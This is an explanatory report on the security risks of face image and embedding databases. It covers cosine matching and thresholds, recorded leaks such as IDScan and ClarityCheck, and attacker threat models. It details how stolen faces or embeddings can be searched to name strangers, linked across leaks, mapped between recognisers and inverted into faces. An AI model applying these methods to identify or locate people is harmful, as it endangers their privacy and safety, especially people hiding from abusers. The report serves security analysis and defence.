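# Security risks of face image and face embedding databases

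## What does a face recognition system store, and how does it compare faces?

Face recognition software estimates whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to compare travellers with their passports, banks to open accounts remotely from a selfie, and police to search collections of mugshots. All of these systems store data to compare new faces with. Some store photographs, some store lists of numbers that a neural network computes from photographs, and many store both, filed under a name or an account number. How much harm a leak can do depends on what the system stores and on the rule it uses to accept a new face as a match.

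### From camera to template

When a customer enrols with a bank by phone, the phone's camera captures a frame of perhaps two million pixel values, most of them wall, shirt and hair. A first neural network, the detector, finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these landmarks fall in the same positions in every image. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that this step, called alignment, raised the accuracy of one well-known system from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

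A second network, the recogniser, turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers, and systems built in 2026 still use both sizes. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers, so there is no entry for, say, the width of the nose.

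*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) describes how a face recognition system reduces a scene of about two million pixel values to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to an embedding of 512 numbers, and finally to one similarity score. Da Hora considers the reduction itself harmful because institutions then treat the numbers as the authority on who someone is, so better accuracy would not resolve the objection.

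At enrolment the system stores the embedding as the customer's template, the reference for all later comparisons. (Practitioners often use "embedding", "feature vector" and "template" interchangeably; here a template is whatever the system stores, which may be a transformed or encrypted embedding.) A template of 512 four-byte numbers takes only 2,048 bytes. This matches the figure in *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a camera surveillance system that stores 2 KB per enrolled person. Each time the customer returns, the system runs the new picture through the same detector, alignment and recogniser, and compares the resulting embedding with the template.

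### The comparison

An embedding is a direction in a space of 512 dimensions. Two embeddings count as similar when they point nearly the same way, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

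Suppose a system stores three numbers per face, and a customer's template is (2, 1, 2). A new selfie of the same customer gives (2, −1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 4 − 1 + 4 = 7. Every list in this example has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 7/(3 × 3), or 0.78. A stranger who looks somewhat like the customer gives (2, −2, 1), for a similarity of 4/9, or 0.44. Another stranger gives (1, 2, −2), for a similarity of 0. The system declares two faces the same person if their similarity is above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.6 admits the customer and rejects both strangers, but 0.4 would also admit the look-alike, and 0.8 would reject the customer.

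Real embeddings behave in much the same way. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, compared tens of thousands of people with one another. For people absent from the recogniser's training data, half of all pairs of strangers had a similarity below about 0.001, and 99% were below 0.11. But one pair in a million scored above 0.53, and a careful operator has to set the threshold with these rare look-alikes in mind.

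A threshold applies only to one recogniser and one way of aligning faces. *City Sentinel* declares a match at a cosine of 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses 0.72, although both rely on an ArcFace network. Commercial products may not report a cosine. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) gave several products' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One product returned 6803.72 and another 0.4118, and both scores meant a strong match. Amazon's Rekognition service returns a "confidence" between 0 and 100, calculated with a formula that Amazon does not publish. Amazon's guidance for law enforcement recommends a threshold of at least 99, according to Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking High Confidence*.

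### How training sorts people

The recogniser learns to measure the similarity between faces by training on a large set of photographs sorted by person. One set that Deng and colleagues used held 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. During training, each person has their own reference direction, or "centre", in the space of embeddings. The procedure adjusts the network and the centres together, in small steps, until each photograph's embedding is closer to the centre of the person it shows than to anyone else's.

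Plain classification stops pressing once the right centre wins, even if it wins barely. That is too weak for telling apart people who were not in the training set. ArcFace therefore handicaps the right answer. Write θ_y for the angle between a photograph and its own person's centre, and θ_j for the angles to everyone else's. Training minimises

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

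with a scale s of 64 and a margin m of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. A photograph that lies 30 degrees from its own centre gets the score of one that lies 59 degrees away, a cosine of 0.52 instead of 0.87, so the procedure keeps pulling it inwards. The loss also falls when the angles to the other centres grow, and this pushes different people apart.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) pursued the same goal without centres by training on triplets: one photograph, a second of the same person, and a third of somebody else. The squared distance between the first two had to be smaller than the squared distance between the first and third by a margin of 0.2.

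On a standard test set of photographs from the web, ArcFace embeddings lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of the same person's embeddings, while the nearest other person's centre was about 67 degrees away. After training, developers discard the reference directions and keep only the network. As Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the network has no built-in representation of any particular person. It extracts identity from faces that usually were not in its training data, so a bank can enrol a new customer without retraining it.

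### Two error rates and one dial

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The true match rate (TMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it correctly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so fewer impostors get in but more legitimate users have to try again. Operators usually choose an acceptable FMR and set the threshold to match. NIST tests algorithms for visa and border use at an FMR of one in a million, and Apple claims about the same figure for the face unlock on its phones.

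Dai and colleagues measured the effect of this strictness. They tested one recogniser on a large public collection of faces, found that about 89% of the people in it also appeared in the recogniser's training data, and repeated the test without those people.

| False match rate | TMR, full collection | TMR, only people absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.54% | 98.35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.29% | 95.51% |
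| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.62% | 80.86% |

For people new to the recogniser, going from the first row to the last meant raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.53, and the system then rejected almost one in five genuine comparisons. The acceptance rate in the last row is the least certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 84%, but the drop is far larger than this uncertainty. The right-hand column matters to a bank because most of its customers don't have photographs in a training set. Published accuracy figures often resemble those in the middle column.

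An FMR is also an average over the pairs of people the tester compared. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on US government photographs and found that false match rates at the same threshold often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In an example from Grother's 2026 talk, which covers men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm's threshold was set for a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000. It confused pairs of Eastern European men about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs of West African men about once in 1,550. An impostor who shares the victim's region of origin, age and sex therefore has a much better chance of being falsely matched than the nominal FMR suggests.

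### Verification and identification

So far, the system has checked the customer's claimed identity against one template, which is called verification or one-to-one comparison. In identification, the system tries to determine who someone is by comparing the new embedding with every template in its database, called the gallery. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to rank the entries by cosine similarity. An operator can accept only candidates above a threshold, or set the threshold to zero and have an investigator look through the top fifty. With a threshold of zero, every search produces candidates, even when the person is not in the gallery.

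False matches become more likely as the gallery being searched grows. At an FMR of one in a million, a stranger compared with a gallery of 12 million people will match about twelve of them on average. Large searches may therefore need an FMR of one in a hundred million or lower, which few developers can measure. By a common rule of thumb, a published FMR should rest on at least ten expected false matches. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* set its threshold using 200 test pairs, which by that rule are too few to establish an FMR below 5%, and its gallery holds up to 50,000 faces.

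Good algorithms can find a person among millions, even from a poor picture taken years later. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself alongside portraits of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search with later and worse pictures. A full-profile photograph from 2014 and a driving-licence photograph from 2021 both returned the 2004 portrait as the first hit, with a high score.

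### Why a face is not stored like a password

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a short string that a one-way function computes from the password. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and checks that the result is identical to the stored hash. A thief who copies the database gets hashes that are hard to turn back into passwords.

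Hashing works for passwords because people type the same password every time. Pictures of the same face vary in light, pose, expression and age, all of which shift the embedding, sometimes by a lot. With one ArcFace recogniser, Dai and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.77 between pictures from the start of a person's folder, and 0.60 between pictures drawn from it at random. A hash function is designed so that the smallest change in the input scrambles the whole output, a property known as the avalanche effect. The hashes of (2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 2) from the example above would therefore not show that the inputs were close. The system could test only whether two embeddings are identical, and they practically never are. Rounding the numbers before hashing them does not solve the problem. Even if each of the 512 numbers independently had a 99% chance of rounding to the same value in both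 photographs, all of them would agree in only about 0.6% of genuine attempts.

Ordinary encryption is reversible, so the system can recover the exact embedding. But encrypted embeddings of similar faces are no longer close together, so the system has to decrypt the template before each comparison. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* that the key must therefore be kept safe while remaining available to the system, and that the decrypted template is in memory at every login attempt, where an intruder can steal it. Encryption still protects a stolen disk or backup if the key was stored elsewhere, but it does little against someone who has taken over the running server.

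When Mai and colleagues wrote their paper, almost all the vendors they knew of stored templates without protection. The exceptions kept templates and keys in dedicated hardware, such as a phone's secure chip. Cryptographers have since worked on templates that a system can compare while they remain transformed or encrypted.

### What the databases hold

Face recognition databases seldom store only embeddings. The government collections that Grother and colleagues used held 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people: mugshots, visa photographs, pictures from applications for immigration benefits, and snapshots from border crossings. Every photograph came with the person's sex and age, along with race for the mugshots and country of birth for the others.

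Companies that check identities remotely compare a scan of an identity card with a live picture from the customer's phone. Their files can contain both the selfie and the scan, which shows the customer's name, birth date and document number. They may also include a short video if the check asks the customer to turn their head or blink. Search galleries can attach any kind of information to a face. Grother's illustrations include a LinkedIn profile and a named passenger on a particular flight and date. In *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*, relatives upload photographs of missing people, and the system records the camera's position and the time for every match.

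Saving space is a weak reason to store an embedding instead of a photograph. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) compressed aligned face pictures to 1,024 bytes, half the size of a typical embedding, to fit them in a barcode on an identity document. With the best common formats, a recogniser still had an equal error rate of 0.09% on a set of studio portraits. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally frequent.

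Operators also have a strong reason to keep the original photographs. Embeddings from two different recognisers are not normally comparable, and Schroff and colleagues had to devise a special training method to make theirs so. An operator who wants a better recogniser therefore has to recompute every template, which is easy with the photographs on file but otherwise means asking everyone to enrol again. Recognisers have improved enough to make upgrading attractive. In Grother's comparison, both 2014 algorithms failed to match two photographs of Lennon that the 2024 and 2025 algorithms matched strongly.

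Ordinary operation also creates copies. *City Sentinel* stores its enrolled embeddings in a database and keeps a copy in working memory, refreshed every five seconds, so that it doesn't have to query the database for each video frame. At the other extreme, a phone may hold only its owner's template and never send it anywhere.

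## What has leaked from face databases, and what can a thief do with it?

The largest reported leak of face pictures in 2026 came from a company that checks driving licences for car rental desks and cannabis shops. News reports tend to use "breach" for several different situations. In an exposure, outsiders could reach the data, whether or not anyone did. In a theft, someone copied it. Misuse occurs when someone uses the copy against the people it describes, for instance by opening an account in their name.

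### IDScan: 153 million records or 13 million people

On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on Nexus, a new criminal site that sold scans of North American identity documents. The sellers claimed to have more than 153 million driving licences. They also offered over 10 million identity cards, over three million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. Their advertisement included a free sample, the licence of Brian Krebs, the journalist who runs KrebsOnSecurity.

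Krebs could check some of this. A blank search on Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records, close to the advertised total. Krebs then asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look them up, and found nine. All nine had travelled on or very near the date stamped on their image files. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk at the same moment, and their timestamps were seconds apart. Zach Edwards, a security researcher, had not rented a car, but a Las Vegas cannabis shop had scanned his licence. Hertz and the shop were both customers of IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, and the FBI opened an inquiry into it that day.

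IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September. The company gave the Illinois attorney general a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people affected, which was first reported in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). A later filing put the number at 13 million, according to *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026).

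One total counts scans and the other counts people, who can each have many scans on file. For both to be right, each person would need an average of 10 to 12 licence scans. That is believable for regular customers of a cannabis shop, but much less so for people who rent a car once a year. IDScan has not explained its estimate, and it told the authorities that it had not seen the whole collection because the sellers wanted payment. Krebs's blank search supports the number of records but cannot show how many people they describe.

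The duration is also in dispute. The sellers claimed to have copied data for over a year, but the company's dates allow for at most five months. Krebs's scan dated from June 2025, but this doesn't prove that the copying had begun by then, because an intruder who arrived in April 2026 could still have found the scan in storage. The copying seems to have continued until the end. Nexus added nearly 400,000 licences in the day Krebs watched it, and new scans could account for that many, since IDScan advertises 21 million checks a month, or about 700,000 a day. However, the sellers may have been uploading a backlog.

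The number of records that included a face is unknown. Krebs's record had six image files, showing the front and back of the licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. All six are pictures of the card, so the only face in them is the small printed portrait. Other records had no images, and Krebs does not say what proportion. The company's notice lists names, contact details, birth dates and document numbers, but no photographs. An earlier version, dated 4 September, listed only names and document numbers. Smalley (2026) noted in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that this version included an instruction to search engines not to index it.

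The theft and the offer for sale are well established, but nobody has publicly traced a fraud to a licence bought on Nexus, which shut down shortly after Krebs's article appeared. IDScan says it knows of no misuse.

### Storage without a lock

Many other leaks happened without a break-in. In August 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported an exposed store of image files belonging to ClarityCheck, a service that identifies people from uploaded photographs. The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* explains that the store's address was in the public code of ClarityCheck's website and that the files had no password. ClarityCheck objected that search engines had not indexed the address, but this is a poor defence because anyone could find it in the site's code.

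Adlam reports in *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed* that the collection held 9,042,977 files totaling 450.2 GB, or about 50 KB per file. The number of people is smaller because the collection included duplicates and cropped or resized copies. The files were open for several months, according to 9to5Mac. Fowler had no access logs to show whether anyone else had downloaded them, so the incident counts as an exposure rather than a confirmed theft.

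Customers upload photos to ClarityCheck to identify other people, so many of the people in the stored photos, some of them children, may never have heard of the service. A second flaw let anyone retrieve possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses by putting a name into certain web addresses. Nobody has shown that the two sets of data could be joined directly, but a thief who worked out the name of someone in a photo could have used it to look up these details.

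Nefos, an Irish firm that ran membership software for cannabis clubs, made a similar mistake. Its system numbered members in sequence and returned a member's full profile to anyone who supplied the number. Boing Boing's *A million passports leaked online by marijuana club portal* reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal counted 1,082,680 member records and 985,841 photographs of identity documents. Azdoufal extracted the data himself, which proves that it could be copied but not that a criminal copied it. Schneier on Security's *One Million Passports Leaked Online* (2026) notes that passports are valuable credentials, and that a minor system that only checked them put them at risk. Every business that keeps passport scans creates another place to steal them from. Edwards expects laws that require online identity checks to create more of these places.

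### Thefts and publications

Criminals certainly took the data in several other cases. In 2025 hackers obtained selfies and identity documents that users of the chat platform Discord had uploaded for age checks. 404 Media's *The Discord Hack is Every User’s Worst Nightmare* describes how they tried to extort the company and posted some people's documents online. Publishing the pictures is itself misuse, even if no one uses them to commit fraud.

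In 2019 hackers stole 100,000 images of travellers from a contractor of the US border agency. According to MSSP Alert, officials said that the contractor had apparently copied the pictures to its own servers without permission. Biometric Update's *Biometric database of Indian police facial recognition app exposed* reports that an Indian police force's app exposed mugshots, along with passwords and details of the officers who used it. Pearson (2024), in *The Breach of a Face Recognition Firm Reveals a Hidden Danger*, covers a breach at Outabox, an Australian firm that scanned faces at the doors of bars and clubs. The leak that affected the largest share of a country's population is probably El Salvador's. In April 2024 the security firm Resecurity reported that criminals had published photographs of about 5.1 million Salvadorans, most of the population, each labelled with the person's national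 identity number.

Criminals also sell sets that combine a person's selfie with their passport or identity card and proof of address. Trend Micro's *Data Dump with Selfies Found in Russian Dark Web Forum* describes an offer of 100,000 documents from such sets for 50,000 US dollars, or 50 cents each.

### Has anyone leaked usable embeddings?

All of these cases concern pictures. The closest thing to a documented leak of face templates came from BioStar 2, a system made by the South Korean company Suprema that opens doors by face or fingerprint. On 5 August 2019 the researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found its database open to the internet, and Suprema closed it eight days later. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) lists 27.8 million records in 23 GB, including over a million fingerprint records, "facial recognition information", pictures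 of users and unencrypted passwords. The average record was about 830 bytes and a typical embedding is 2,048 bytes, so most of the records must have been something smaller, such as entries in a door log. vpnMentor does not say how many people's face data it found.

The parties also disagreed about what the biometric records were. vpnMentor wrote that Suprema stored actual fingerprints. Suprema replied that the files held templates from which nobody could reconstruct a complete fingerprint or face. The company concluded that fingerprints and face data had not been compromised, but a Belgian regulator had stated the opposite, according to Bloomberg's *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*. Suprema also said that the breach affected far fewer users than the press supposed. Rotem disputed this in Silicon UK's *Biometrics Database Breach Not So Big, Says Suprema*.

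If Suprema's description was right, face templates were exposed in 2019. Suprema's reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because Mai and colleagues had published a method for rebuilding faces from templates two years earlier. But nobody has published a test showing that the BioStar 2 templates would work for matching or reconstruction, so we don't know whether they were usable. vpnMentor advised storing a hash instead, as for a password, but that would not have worked.

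The second candidate is Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which uses face recognition on its visitors. In June 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters published 45 GB of the arena owner's data. The Next Web's *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data* reported that the data included biometric surveillance logs from up to 26 million visitors. A lawsuit made a similar allegation within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Madison Square Garden Sued After ShinyHunters Data Leak News* (2026). But *Madison Square Garden Sports Data Breach* (2026), the entry in Have I Been Pwned, a catalogue of leaks that people can search for their own address, lists names, contact details and customer service records, and no biometric data. *Hackers Claim to Leak Stolen Madison Square Garden Data* says that reporters who looked at a sample found an email from a man complaining about face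 recognition. There is no public evidence that the files contain embeddings.

No well-documented leak has yet put a confirmed set of usable face embeddings into criminal hands, but that is weak evidence that no such leak has happened. Companies describe stolen data in broad legal categories, and IDScan's notices omitted even the photographs that Krebs had seen. A reporter could also easily overlook a column of 512 numbers.

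A thief who steals only photographs can still get embeddings, because anyone can run a public recogniser on a picture and get an embedding in a fraction of a second. Turning an embedding back into a picture requires template inversion, which is harder and less exact. For most purposes, a leak of photographs is therefore worse than a leak of the embeddings computed from them.

### What the thief wants, knows and can reach

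In security research, a threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and access. A thief with face data may want to impersonate the victim to get past a face check at a bank or a door, or to identify a person in a new picture. The thief may also want to link two records that belong to the same person, such as a gym membership and an anonymous dating profile, which is possible without learning the person's name. Another possible goal is profiling, which means inferring traits such as age, sex or ethnicity, known as soft-biometric attributes.

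A thief may have an image, an embedding, a name, or the recogniser that produced the embedding. An embedding is of little use for comparing faces without that recogniser. This gives limited protection, because many systems build on published networks and a thief may only have to guess which one was used.

An attacker's access to the face recognition system matters mostly for impersonation. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a photograph or a mask. In an injection attack, an attacker who controls the phone or computer that supplies the video replaces the camera's signal with other images. An attacker with black-box access can submit pictures and see the system's output without knowing the network's parameters. If the output includes the similarity score, the attacker can repeatedly alter a forged face to raise it.

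An intruder who can edit a face database may not need a stolen face, because he can enrol his own under an employee's name and use it to get in. Biometric Update's *Millions of unencrypted biometric fingerprint and face records exposed to web* reports that the researchers had enough access to BioStar 2 to change and add entries.

A thief who impersonates someone has to use a live system, whose operator can limit attempts, check for forgery and call the police. But identifying, linking and profiling people happens on the thief's own computer, where the operator can't detect it or slow it down.

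| Stolen data | What it makes possible | What the thief still needs | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photograph without a name | Fake profiles; searching the web for the person; linking to other photographs | A search tool or public recogniser | ClarityCheck (exposure) |
| Photograph with name and address | Naming and locating a stranger from a new picture | A public recogniser | IDScan (theft); El Salvador (published) |
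| Scan of an identity document | Applying for credit; forging the document | A lender or service with weak checks | IDScan (theft); Nefos (exposure) |
| Document with matching selfie | Attempting to open an account remotely | A way past the live camera check | Discord (theft) |
| Embedding without a name | Linking records; predicting traits; perhaps rebuilding the face | The recogniser or a good substitute | None confirmed; BioStar 2 disputed |
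| Embedding with a name | The same, and naming strangers | The recogniser or a good substitute | None confirmed; BioStar 2 disputed |
| Administrator's password | Replacing someone's template with the thief's own | Access to the running system | BioStar 2 (exposure) |

A stolen portrait can easily fool a face recogniser because a good picture closely resembles the victim. The thief must also get past a separate check that a live person is in front of a real camera. This is why Adlam advises people in the ClarityCheck files not to reset their passwords because of the photograph alone. A face picture by itself does not open an email or bank account, and Adlam considers fake profiles and more convincing scam messages the more immediate danger.

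A thief can use leaked document scans to attack the part of an identity check that examines the card. Remote checks often examine the card before they compare the face, and some use infrared and ultraviolet images to tell a genuine card from a copy. Proof, an identity verification vendor, calls a collection of such images a database of answers to the test. That description is reasonable for checks that accept image files from a customer, but less so when a clerk holds the physical card. The infrared and ultraviolet scans add nothing to the picture of the face.

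### Putting a name to a stranger

A thief who has a leaked photograph without a name can try to identify the person by searching for them on the web. vpnMentor's *Nearly 500k UK Health Club Chain Members' Images Exposed* reports that the researcher who found the pictures ran a random sample through a reverse image search and easily identified several members. The sample was limited and the report gives no success rate, but the result shows that removing the names from a collection of portraits doesn't make it anonymous.

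If the leaked photographs carry names, a thief can try to identify a stranger by taking their picture in the street, computing its embedding and searching the leaked collection for the nearest match. Police forces already use licence photographs in the same way. Consumer Reports counted 21 US states that let federal agencies such as the FBI search their licence and identity photographs. *Activists Worry About Potential Abuse of Face Scans for ICE* (Bajak, 2019) reported that at least three states had scanned millions of licence photographs for the immigration authorities without the drivers' knowledge. Such searches at least leave records that outsiders can request, which is how these became known.

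No one has published a test of face search on the Nexus scans, but recognisers' error rates allow an estimate of how well it would work. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search through 153 million licences would return about 153 wrong people on average, or fewer if many records are duplicates. At the same false match rate, the recogniser that Dai and colleagues tested also missed almost one in five genuine matches among people new to it. A thief with no other clue to someone's identity would often get a long list or nothing.

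A thief usually has some clue to who a stranger is, such as where they live. Krebs found 473,673 licences from Ontario on Nexus. If the thief knows that the stranger lives there, searching only those licences at the same threshold gives an average of about half a false match, which the thief may be able to rule out by looking at the portraits. Narrowing the search by sex and age, which licences also state, helps less than the smaller number of licences would suggest. Most false matches occur between people of the same sex and similar age, so this filter mainly removes people whom the recogniser would have rejected anyway.

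Poor image quality could make the search fail, since a licence portrait is small and often has a security pattern printed over it. Hurtik and Sochor showed with 1 KB portraits that small size alone is not much of an obstacle. But their portraits started as digital photographs, and scans of printed cards may give worse results.

People in hiding have the most to lose. Larry Baldwin, an analyst at the security company Cybera, told Krebs that the service endangered people who had fled domestic violence and witnesses living under new identities. Even after moving and changing their names, they cannot alter their appearance enough to defeat current face matching. An abusive former partner already has old photographs of the victim and could match them against a leaked licence collection to find the victim's new name and address.

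### Is it true that a face cannot be reset?

Almost every report of a biometric leak points out that a victim can change a password but not a face. vpnMentor (2019) wrote that people in the BioStar 2 database might be affected for the rest of their lives. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2019) called biometric data "impossible to reset" in a letter to Suprema.

The comparison with passwords fails because a face is not a secret that only its owner has. People show their faces to everyone they meet, and many have posted hundreds of pictures of themselves under their own names. Trend Micro's *Leaked Today, Exploited for Life* warns that criminals could exploit stolen biometric features ten years from now, but much of its advice concerns pictures that people publish themselves. If anyone with a customer's photograph could get past a bank's face check, the bank was already vulnerable before the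 leak. Its security has to come from checking that the customer is present, and it can improve that check after a leak even though customers can't change their faces.

An operator whose embeddings are stolen can switch to another recogniser or to a transformed template, so that the stolen embeddings no longer match the new ones directly. This works only if the thief has no picture. A thief with a stolen photograph can run the new recogniser on it, and a thief with only an embedding could rebuild a picture from it and do the same.

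So the saying is a poor argument about logging in but a much better one about being recognised, because a face keeps identifying its owner for a long time. Grother's portrait from 2004 was still the first hit for a photograph taken 17 years later. An old leak may even become more valuable, because recognisers keep improving, and a picture too poor to search with when it leaked may be good enough a decade later. By then, the passwords in the same leak will have expired and many of the addresses will be out of date.

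How much a leak adds therefore depends on what was already public. If someone's full name and dozens of clear portraits are on a professional networking site, one more selfie gives an impersonator almost nothing new. A licence scan still adds a birth date, a document number and a home address, all tied to the face. Edwards considers this link between name, address and photograph the most damaging part of the IDScan theft. A government can issue a new document number, but Proof doubts that any state will do so for 153 million licences.

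Where a picture was collected can also reveal something about the person in it. A picture in the Nefos files shows that the person joined a cannabis club, and some people could lose a job or a visa over that. The IDScan timestamps record when someone presented a licence, precisely enough that Krebs could work out at which counter.

Ordinary web photographs are already good enough for matching, so higher image quality is of limited extra use to a thief. A video of someone turning their head for an identity check would be more useful, because it shows the face from several sides and making the movements that such checks require. Infrared images of the face would also help a thief attack cameras that work in infrared. The published accounts of IDScan, ClarityCheck, Nefos and Discord mention neither.

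A leaked face database adds the most to what a thief could already find online when the person has kept their pictures off the internet. A face search engine cannot find someone who has no photographs online, but licence offices and national identity registers photograph nearly every adult, including people who have tried hardest not to be found.

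## Can a stolen embedding be traced to a name or turned back into a face?

Nobody can tell whose face a stolen embedding describes just by reading it, but a thief can link it to another record of the same person or use template inversion to generate an image of a face from it. Linking is easier, and it reveals the person's name if the other record includes it.

### Linking with the same recogniser

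A thief who has the recogniser that produced a stolen embedding can run an ordinary face search for it through named photographs, with the usual error rates. An unnamed embedding is therefore about as anonymous as an unnamed photograph.

A thief can also link two leaks that contain no names, but the large number of comparisons produces many false matches. If each leak holds 100,000 people and 5,000 of them are in both, comparing everyone in one leak with everyone in the other takes ten billion comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, that produces about 10,000 false links. A recogniser that finds 81% of genuine matches at that threshold, as in the strict test by Dai, Taha and colleagues, would also find about 4,000 of the 5,000 true links. More than two thirds of the links would therefore be wrong, and the thief would need other details, such as a home town, to sort them.

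### Translating between recognisers

Embeddings from different recognisers look unrelated. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* compared faces across pairs of independently trained recognisers, and fewer than 1% of searches ranked the right person first. At a false match rate of 1%, the true match rate was also about 1%, as guessing would give. Earlier researchers had taken such results to mean that retraining the recogniser makes stolen embeddings useless.

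But the two sets of embeddings have more in common than these figures suggest. ArcFace's training loss depends only on the angles between embeddings and centres, so rotating them all together leaves the loss unchanged. Two training runs can therefore produce the same arrangement of people in different orientations.

In the earlier three-number example, the customer's template was (2, 1, 2) and a new selfie gave (2, −1, 2), for a similarity of 0.78. Suppose a second recogniser differs from the first only by a half turn, which flips the signs of the first two numbers. It gives (−2, 1, 2) for the selfie, and the similarity to the old template drops to 0.11. Flipping the two signs back restores the similarity to 0.78.

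A thief doesn't know the rotation, but can estimate it from photographs that have gone through both recognisers. Write x_i for the first recogniser's embedding of photograph i and y_i for the second's, and stack these rows into matrices X and Y. The least-squares map is the matrix W that brings the translated embeddings as close as possible to the real ones:

W = argmin Σ_i ‖x_i W − y_i‖² = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

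The thief translates a stolen embedding by multiplying it by W. This matrix has 512 × 512 unknown entries and each photograph supplies 512 equations, so the formula requires at least 512 photographs. Fewer are enough if W is restricted to a rotation. The best rotation is UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two rotations (or reflections) with a stretch in between.

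McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, tested both kinds of map on ten public recognisers with different training photographs, network designs and loss functions. They fitted each map on 11,856 images from IJB-C, a difficult public test set, and then compared embeddings across all 90 ordered pairs of recognisers. At an FMR of 1%, the mean TMR was 96% for the recognisers on their own, 95% after a linear map and 91% after a rotation alone. Many of the rotations worked nearly as well when fitted on only 256 images.

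A false match rate of 1% is very lenient. At 0.1%, embeddings from the best recognisers still translated well, but those from weaker ones did worse, and some pairs failed at stricter settings.

*Compatibility of Face Embeddings* repeated the experiment with newer recognisers and tested only on people who had not been used for fitting. After a linear translation or a rotation, the mean TMR at an FMR of 1% was between 64% and 97%, depending on the photo collection. The right person came first in 90% to nearly 100% of searches, but the TMR is a better guide to the method's accuracy. The search results are probably too high because the list being searched seems to have included the same photograph that the search started from, processed by the other recogniser.

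Maps fitted on one collection also worked on another, with a mean TMR of 88%. General-purpose image networks not trained to recognise faces translated less well, with mean TMRs of 22% to 32%. More flexible, curved maps added little for any of the networks. The paper's explanation is that all the networks capture the same few ways faces vary. These variations form a curved surface in embedding space, but ordinary photographs cover such a small part of it that a flat approximation is good enough.

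McNeely-White and colleagues have also linked embeddings from recognisers that they could not access. In AIDA, a US defence research programme, two participants supplied embeddings of faces from the same images, labelled only with random identifiers. The researchers used the shared identifiers to pair the embeddings, fit a map between the two sets, and match up faces that they had never seen. A thief with two leaked databases might use email addresses to pair the embeddings of people who appear in both, then fit a map that would help to link the rest. These pairs would be noisier than the ones in AIDA, because two companies rarely hold the same photograph of a customer. Neither study tested this case.

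Replacing the recogniser after a theft thus protects customers less than it seems to, even against a thief who has no photographs. Honest operators can use the same map to convert old templates for a new recogniser without re-enrolling everyone, if they accept some loss of accuracy. The evidence is weakest for naming one person among millions. At an FMR of 1%, a search through a million faces returns about 10,000 strangers, and it is hard to tell from the published averages how well translated embeddings work at the thresholds such a search requires.

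### Learning to draw a face from its template

Privacy rules sometimes treat templates as safer to store than face images. Chinese regulations in force since June 2025, for example, generally forbid organisations from keeping raw face images without separate consent. Template inversion weakens the case for such rules.

Many different pictures give nearly the same embedding, so a thief cannot recover the original photograph with its background and clothing. But to turn the stolen embedding back into a face, the thief only has to find a face whose embedding is close to it.

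The usual method of turning an embedding back into a face requires no knowledge of the victims. The attacker collects public photographs, runs them through the recogniser and stores each photograph with its embedding. The attacker then uses these pairs to train a second neural network to generate, from an embedding, an image that resembles the matching photograph. After training, the network can generate a face from any stolen embedding produced by the same recogniser.

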